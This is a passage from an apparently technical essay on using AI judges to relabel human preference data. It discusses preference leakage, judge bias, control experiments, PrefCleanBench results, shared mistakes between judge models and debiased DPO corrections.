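The study went beyond relabeling by pairing an answer by the teacher with one by the policy, because this produced better policies than pairing two answers by the policy. Whenever the critic chose the teacher's answer, DPO also trained the policy to write more like the teacher. Strict relabeling adds no new text, and each hard label carries at most one bit of information, so labels for the roughly 41,000 prompts in the feedback stage would total at most about 5 kilobytes.

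Labels on fixed answers can still improve a policy where there is no human mistake, as GPT-4o's labels did for truthfulness in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. But labels can only favor answers in the data.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this limit with a simulated choice among 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on accurate labels for pairs of the student's answers improves the student, but it still performs much worse than a model that imitates the teacher, because the pairs contain hardly any excellent answers to reward. Similarly, if nearly all the old answers invent facts, even a perfect judge has few good examples to choose from.

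The strength of the effect also depends on the training method. With PPO, GPT-4's feedback improved Mistral 7B's win rate by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 points with DPO. The researchers suspect that their limited computing budget reduced PPO's gains.

GPT-4's double role makes part of the comparison hard to interpret. It favored AI feedback, but it may also have favored imitation, since GPT-4 was grading policies that had learned to write like GPT-4. These win rates came from AI evaluators, so we don't know how much of the advantage people would have seen.

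### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied this kind of favoritism directly. Let $J$ be a judge related to the model that generated the policy's training data, $J'$ an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality, and $S$ the score each gives to an answer $y$ by the trained policy $\pi$. Preference leakage then means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[S_J(y\mid x)\big] > \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[S_{J'}(y\mid x)\big]$$

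The definition covers three relationships between the data generator and the judge:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same model family, such as two versions of GPT.

To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge these student models against each other. They used base versions of Mistral and Qwen because earlier instruction tuning might have introduced text from other language models.

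In one comparison, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student's answers to those of Gemini's student 55.1% of the time, while Gemini preferred the GPT-4o student's answers 36.8% of the time. Both judges compared the same answers, so the 18.3-point gap comes entirely from the judges.

Li and colleagues turn such gaps into a preference leakage score. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and $A_i$ is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, the score is

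$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{11}-A_1}{A_1} + \frac{W_{22}-A_2}{A_2}\right)$$

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini in this example is 18.4%. When the students are evenly matched, the score roughly equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points, and each judge is only half that far from their average.

These are the scores for Mistral students in the comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini:

| How the judge influenced the student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
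|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, for the same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| The same, for different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote them | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family wrote them | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Judge supplied only preference labels | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

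Not every pair of judges showed leakage. For GPT-4o and Llama, the average score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. This doesn't prove both judges were fair, because the score compares them only with each other. If GPT-4o and Llama overrated both students equally, the bias would cancel out.

The score also doesn't show which of two judges caused a gap. To find out, three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 questions. Compared with the annotators' majority verdicts, Gemini favored its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

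Style and formatting seem to account for much of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The judges recognized their students' answers with accuracy close to chance, so a judge can apparently favor an answer without knowing where it came from.

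Prompting the judge to be fair does not reliably reduce its bias. On human-labeled pairs, a prompt that warned the judge against favoritism left its measured bias almost unchanged, at 18.3 compared with 17.8 without the warning. Adjusting the verdicts using similar held-out examples reduced the bias to 7.3.

### When the judge supplied only labels

The last row of the table comes closest to relabeling. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on answers written by people. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini choose between two answers to each prompt, and used DPO to train one student on each model's choices. The average score was 5.2%, less than a quarter of the score for students that had imitated the judge's text.

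That lower figure is the better guide to strict relabeling. The two policies start from the same model, so any text from the judge's family in that model's earlier training should favor both about equally, and only the effect of the labels differs. If the developer also has the judge or a related model write new answers, the higher figures become relevant.

The 5.2% is still an average over all kinds of questions. It comes from one pair of judges and one small student model, with no reported significance test. Among students that had imitated a judge's text, leakage was weakest in mathematics and stronger on subjective tasks such as writing. Judging padding and flattery is also largely subjective, so those faults could inflate scores by more than the average. In the padding example, the whole reported improvement came from the judge's failure to recognize padding as a fault.

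Labels may also carry over a judge's preferences that are unrelated to the answers' quality. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, passed such a preference from a judge to another copy of the same model through preference labels alone. The effect was weaker when the judge gave its verdicts in ordinary text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found small effects of this kind from a judge's scores, but detected none when the judge and student came from different model families.

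### Why agreement on rankings is not enough

The ranking of models on Arena-Hard has a correlation of 0.967 with a ranking based on human votes. Defenders of AI judges can cite this as evidence that judges usually agree with people about which system is better, and it is useful to a developer choosing among very different models. But the same benchmark also produced a leakage score of 28.7%. Both results are possible because most of the models in such a ranking differ so much in quality that a modest bias hardly changes their order.

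*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on the automatic evaluation of written reports, warns that weak systems can inflate these correlations because such systems are easy to tell apart from the rest. It mentions a comparison of 75 systems in which automatic and manual rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A tau of 0.89 allows about 153 of the 2,775 pairs of systems to be in the wrong order. The automatic ranking could therefore reverse the order of the top 18 systems and still reach 0.89 if it ranked all the others correctly.

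A relabeling experiment compares two policies that share a starting model, prompts and training answers. They are probably more alike than most adjacent systems in a public ranking, so a high correlation between the judge's ranking and the public one across dozens of systems is weak evidence that the judge can order these two.

Overall rankings also combine many qualities. *JudgeProfile* (2026) models a judge's overall verdict as a weighted combination of its verdicts on separate attributes, while noting that real judges may change the weights from one prompt to another. Suppose people score a model by its percentage of correct answers minus a fifth of its percentage of padded answers, and the judge ignores padding:

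| | Correct | Padded | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 68 | 80 |
| Model B | 70% | 40% | 62 | 70 |
| Model C | 55% | 50% | 45 | 55 |
| Model D | 40% | 30% | 34 | 40 |

People and the judge rank the models identically because the models differ mainly in correctness. But if two policies both answer 70% of questions correctly and pad 60% and 20% of their answers, people give them 58 and 66 points, respectively, while the judge gives both 70.

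A judge that closely reproduces people's votes may miss the same faults they do, so someone who blames human raters can't easily defend the judge by citing its agreement with them.

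## Experiments that separate the explanations

A developer who has trained one policy on human labels and one on judge labels can't tell which difference between the labels removed a failure. To find out, the developer needs control arms, which are additional training runs on the same prompts and answers, each with labels that differ in one known way.

| Arm | Labels | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
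| Corrected errors | Human labels, with only the adjudicated rater errors reversed | The raters' errors caused the failure |
| Removal | Human labels, with all flipped pairs deleted | The disputed labels did harm, whether or not the judge's are right |
| Random removal | Human labels, with as many random pairs deleted | Less training is enough |
| Restored noise | Judge labels, with random reversals until they are as inconsistent as human ones | The judge's consistency removed the failure |
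| Second judge | Labels from a judge of another model family | The first judge's own leanings removed the failure |

All arms need to start from the same model, use hard labels, and get the same number of attempts at tuning the penalty $\beta$. Devanathan and colleagues more than closed the gap between their two label sets by tuning $\beta$ alone.

To restore human-like noise to AI labels, the developer has raters label some pairs twice and measures how often they contradict themselves. Raters contradict themselves more on close pairs, so most of the reversed AI verdicts should be on those pairs. AlpacaFarm spread the reversals evenly across all pairs, which probably mislabeled more of the clear cases than real raters would.

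### Adjudicating labels and counting failures

The corrected-errors arm depends on knowing which flipped pairs are rater errors, meaning labels the rater would withdraw after careful checking. Adjudicators should therefore have the instructions and a search engine, but should not see the rater's verdict or the judge's. They also need a way to record that both choices are defensible, or they will count matters of taste as errors.

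*ARHN* (2026), a study of document search, used a similar procedure. Search models learn partly from documents marked as not answering a query, and some of these marks are wrong. The researchers had language models relabel such documents. Two people then labeled 500 pairs of queries and documents without seeing the models' verdicts, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.31 between the human labels and the smallest model's, and 0.37 for the largest model. The sample favored difficult cases, but with agreement this modest, a developer needs to check a model's reversals before counting them as corrections.

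Human checking costs much more than AI scoring. Yeh and Li estimate that GPT-4o's scores for about 160,000 Anthropic pairs cost around $350. At Lambert's lowest figure of a dollar per human preference, having two people judge 3,000 flipped pairs would cost $6,000, and careful work costs more.

People who don't know which policy wrote an answer, or fact-checkers with sources, should then count the failure in every arm, since the judge may overlook faults that its own labels encouraged. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 30% requires checking about 350 answers per policy, and a drop from 30% to 26% requires about 2,000. With two original policies and five control arms, detecting the smaller drop would take about 14,000 checks, even with one training run per arm. Galatolo and Beloucif estimate that repeating their main automatic evaluation with people would take about 20,000 judgments,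 so they checked only a small part of it by hand.

### An invented example

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and the judge flips 3,000 of them. Adjudicators find that 1,200 of the flips correct a rater's error, 1,300 concern matters of taste, and 500 are the judge's own errors. The failure is inventing facts, and blinded fact-checkers count it in 2,000 answers from each policy:

| Labels | Answers with invented facts |
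|---|---|
| Human labels | 40% |
| Human labels, with the 1,200 errors corrected | 30% |
| Judge labels, with noise restored | 26% |
| Judge labels | 12% |

If repeated training runs give similar figures, the raters' errors contributed to the failure. Correcting them removes 10 of the 28 percentage points between the two original policies (40% and 12%), but the remaining 18 points need another explanation. A developer who saw only the original two figures would have greatly overestimated the effect of the raters' errors.

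The judge's consistency also matters, because restoring noise to its labels raises the failure rate from 12% to 26%. Even then, the policy trained on them invents facts less often than the one trained on human labels. The remaining 14-point gap could come from corrected errors, the judge's taste, or mistakes by the judge that happen to discourage invention. For example, a judge that wrongly rejects true but surprising details might teach a policy to leave out details in general, including false ones.

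The 10 points from correcting errors and the 14 points from noise overlap, so the judge's taste doesn't necessarily account for the other 4 of the 28 points. Some of the raters' errors were random slips, so correcting them also reduced the noise. And if the developer restores noise by reversing 20% of the judge's labels at random, this undoes about 240 of the 1,200 corrections.

The arms also start from different labels, since the developer corrected errors in noisy human labels but added noise to consistent judge labels. Correcting the same errors may have a larger effect when the other labels are consistent. To test this, the developer could take the judge's labels and put back only the 1,200 errors. If the failure rate rose from 12% to 33%, the errors would account for 21 points in this comparison and 10 in the original one, and both figures would be correct for the labels used.

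The relative size of the effects depends on the scale. In percentage points, correcting the errors achieves 36% of the total improvement, and restoring noise undoes 50% of it. Log odds are an equally reasonable scale, because a difference in reward acts on the odds of an answer, and on that scale the shares are 28% and 60%.

One more arm would make the result for rater errors more convincing. The developer could reverse 1,200 of the human labels that adjudicators classed as matters of taste. If this also lowered the failure rate by about 10 points, then moving labels toward the judge's preferences would have the same effect whether or not the labels were errors.

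The example also doesn't cover the 7,000 pairs on which the rater and judge agreed, and both may have made the same mistake on some of them. Those mistakes are in both label sets, so they can't explain the difference between the policies, but leaving them out would make the raters' error rate look lower than it is. The adjudicators should therefore also review a random sample of the unflipped pairs.

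### Removing disputed pairs in PrefCleanBench

The largest test of removing labels against reversing them is PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li's benchmark of 13 ways to clean preference data. It covers the Anthropic dialogues (160,800 training pairs), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996), UltraFeedback (54,825) and HelpSteer2 (8,677). UltraFeedback's original labels come from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF's come from people working with AI, so only the Anthropic dialogues and HelpSteer2 provide a direct test on purely human labels.

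By the average score from a separate reward model, removing the pairs that GPT-4o disputed beat reversing their labels on UltraFeedback, as it had on the other three datasets. Yeh and Li also tried three methods based on other reward models. Two used a committee of six public models: one marked a pair when a majority disagreed with its label, and the other only when all six did. The third trained eight reward models on the dataset itself and marked the pairs whose labels they supported least. Across all four methods, including GPT-4o's, removal beat reversal in 13 of 16 comparisons.

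These are the average rewards for removal, along with a method that selects pairs by their prompts and ignores the labels:

| Pairs removed | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Disputed by GPT-4o | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| Disputed by most of six reward models | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
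| Disputed by all six | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Least supported by the dataset's own reward models | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| All except 6,000 with complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Removing the pairs whose labels most of the six models disagreed with gave the best result of all 13 methods on every dataset. With Llama3-8B, it also beat training on the uncleaned data in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training method. Yeh and Li attribute this result to the variety of judges. When both answers are harmful, a single judge agrees with the label about half the time by chance, and the pair stays. A committee is more likely to split, so the pair is more likely to be removed.

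This is good practical advice, but weak evidence that the removed labels were errors. The prompt-based method never checks whether a label is right. It cut the Anthropic data by 96%, yet the resulting policy scored higher than the one trained without the pairs that GPT-4o disputed. The same was true for PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Better prompts may explain this, but so may shorter training. Yeh and Li trained for one epoch with batches of 64 pairs, so DPO made about 2,500 updates on the full Anthropic set and only 94 on the reduced one. A control that removes pairs at random could separate these explanations, but PrefCleanBench doesn't include one.

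The PKU-SafeRLHF result is also hard to explain simply as rater error. Removing every pair that most of the six models disputed raised the average reward by a third, but removing only the pairs that all six disputed cut it by nearly half. Variation between training runs may explain part of this. On the Anthropic dialogues, removing the 10%, 20% and 30% of pairs that the dataset's own reward models supported least gave scores of 6.143, 5.931 and 6.333. GPT-4o's gain of 0.112 on the same data is smaller than the differences between those scores.

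The results also depend on the grader. GPT-4o compared the policies using the same prompt it had used to clean the data. On the Anthropic dialogues, it judged that the policy trained without the disputed pairs won or tied against the original in only 49% of comparisons, while the policy trained with those pairs' labels reversed did so in 57%. The separate reward model had ranked the two treatments in the opposite order.

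### Why removal still follows the judge's taste

Deleting flipped pairs leaves only those on which the judge agreed with the rater. The judge's preferences therefore determine which human labels are used to train the policy, even though no judge label replaces a human one.

In the earlier invented example, raters choose the padded answer in 60 of 100 pairs and the judge chooses it in 40. If their choices are independent, both choose the padded answer in 24 pairs and both choose the unpadded one in another 24. Removing the 52 pairs where they disagree leaves an even split, so the remaining labels no longer favor padding, although no one has shown that any label was wrong.

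In general, if raters choose the padded answer with probability $p$ and the judge chooses it with probability $q$, its share of the remaining pairs is

$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

Once the pairs on which the raters and judge disagree are removed, the padded answer's lead in reward under the Bradley–Terry model is the sum of the leads it would have under each set of labels alone. Opposite biases therefore offset each other, but removal can make a bias worse when the judge shares it with the raters. For example, if the raters and judge each choose the padded answer 60% of the time, removing their disagreements raises its share to 69%.

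Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the marked labels were wrong, because the datasets have no verified labels. They suggest building a benchmark in which people have verified at least some of the labels.

### A second judge with the same mistakes

If a failure disappears when one AI judge supplies the labels but returns when a judge from another model family supplies them, the first judge's biases may explain why it disappeared. The second judge may also be less accurate or less consistent. If the failure doesn't return, the result doesn't depend on the first judge alone, though judges from different families can still share a bias.

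Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance. For a choice between two answers, with each model simply naming one, their measure becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

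where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the models agree, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Suppose two judges each label 80% of adjudicated pairs correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 68% of pairs. If they actually agree on 84%, then $\kappa$ is 0.5 and both are wrong on 12% of pairs instead of the expected 4%. The second judge repeats 60% of the first judge's mistakes, so it's a poor check on them.

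Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered 8,707 difficult questions correctly. They measured the similarity between judges and models separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly (51% against 41%).

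More accurate models deserve higher scores and may also be more similar to a good judge, so accuracy could produce a correlation between similarity and score. When Goel and colleagues held accuracy constant, the correlation fell from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine judges.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. A developer who picks two of the strongest judges may therefore get less independent verdicts than expected. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Goel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that similarity causes favorable scores. Their measure works only on questions with right answers, so it can't detect two judges' shared preference for short answers.

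Changing the judge can also affect what the policy learns. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The larger model gained more when the two made different mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy. A policy trained on a second judge's labels might therefore invent fewer facts because those labels contain information the policy lacks, regardless of what the human raters got wrong.

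The second-judge arm is most informative when the developer first tests both judges on the adjudicated pairs. The developer can then report how many of the first judge's 500 errors the second repeats.

### Sending selected pairs to people

Some methods keep most of the judge's labels and use people only where they seem needed. To correct mistakes in GPT-4o's labels, Xu and colleagues reversed the ones their reward model contradicted most, sent the next group to human annotators, and repeated the process with a new reward model. They also tested assigning the same number of human labels to random pairs.

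Xu and colleagues altered some of the human labels in this experiment. They trained a reward model on the raters' original labels, then reversed the ones it disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels for the Anthropic dialogues and 20% for the Reddit summaries. They used the resulting labels as the correct answers throughout, without having anyone relabel the pairs. The earlier finding that their method beats full human annotation is therefore about these altered labels.

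Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the policies on about 4,000 prompts from each dataset:

| Win rate against the model before DPO | Anthropic dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Altered human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o labels, with altered human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o labels, with altered human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |

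Replacing the original human labels with GPT-4o's brought no improvement on either dataset. Reversing some of the human labels, as chosen by a reward model trained on those same labels, clearly helped on the Anthropic dialogues, by 4.7 points. This fits the noise explanation, because the reward model could remove inconsistencies without copying another judge's verdicts. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced. But PrefCleanBench found that a similar treatment, which reversed the labels least supported by reward models trained on the dataset, lowered the average reward on the Anthropic dialogues from 6.001 to 5.248.

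Selecting pairs for human labeling did better than choosing them at random, but some of the advantage may come from more consistent labels instead of better use of human effort. In the selected arm, the final reward model relabeled the whole dataset before DPO, while the random arm kept GPT-4o's labels for the pairs that humans hadn't labeled.

Statistical theory suggests choosing evenly matched pairs instead, because a reward model learns most from a label when its outcome is uncertain, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their survey. If $p$ is the probability that a rater chooses the first answer, the information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for one at 90%. Even pairs may be the best for learning human preferences, but they are a poor sample for estimating how often raters make mistakes, because raters contradict themselves most on these pairs and often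 decide by taste. The adjudicators need a random sample of the flipped pairs to estimate that rate.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels barely changes the average, so it leaves most of the judge's bias in place. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead use the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it. Their method, debiased DPO, starts with $N$ judge-labeled pairs and $n$ pairs that have both a judge label $\hat z$ and a human label $z$. If $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair, the corrected loss is

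$$L = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j)-\ell_j(z_j)\big]$$

The weight $w_j$ adjusts for differences between the models that wrote the two sets of answers. With strict relabeling, the answers come from the same source, so the weight is 1.

When the judge and rater agree, the two losses in the brackets cancel. When they disagree, the correction adds $\beta h/n$ to the loss, where $h$ is the log-ratio gap in favor of the judge's choice. Training can then lower the loss by moving the policy toward the rater's choice. With 10,000 judge labels and 500 human ones, each disagreement in the small set weighs as much as 20 pairs in the large one.

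Xia and colleagues also give a version for IPO, which corrects the estimated probability that people prefer the policy's answers and doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. They report that in tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, both methods produce policies that perform nearly as well as one trained entirely on human labels. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction, drawn from causal inference, to image-generating diffusion models and reports results at least as good as training on human labels alone.

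Both approaches treat human labels as the standard and the judge's departures from them as bias. This suits a developer who wants to satisfy the raters at lower cost, but it can't show that the raters were wrong. If raters mistakenly choose padded answers in 60% of pairs and the judge does so in 40%, the correction raises the 40% to 60%.

A developer could change this by using adjudicated labels for the small set. In the invented example, a random 500 of the 10,000 pairs would contain about 150 flipped pairs. Adjudicators would keep the judge's label for the roughly 60 that were rater errors and the rater's label for the other 90. The corrected loss would then estimate the loss for the corrected-errors arm, and adjudicators would review about 150 flipped pairs instead of 3,000.

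The drawback of this saving is that the whole correction would depend on those 90 pairs. The term $\beta h/n$ has no lower limit, so a large model could keep reducing its loss by memorizing those pairs. The developer would still have to adjudicate more pairs, keep them out of training, and use them to check that the policy had learned the correction and not just the 90 examples.
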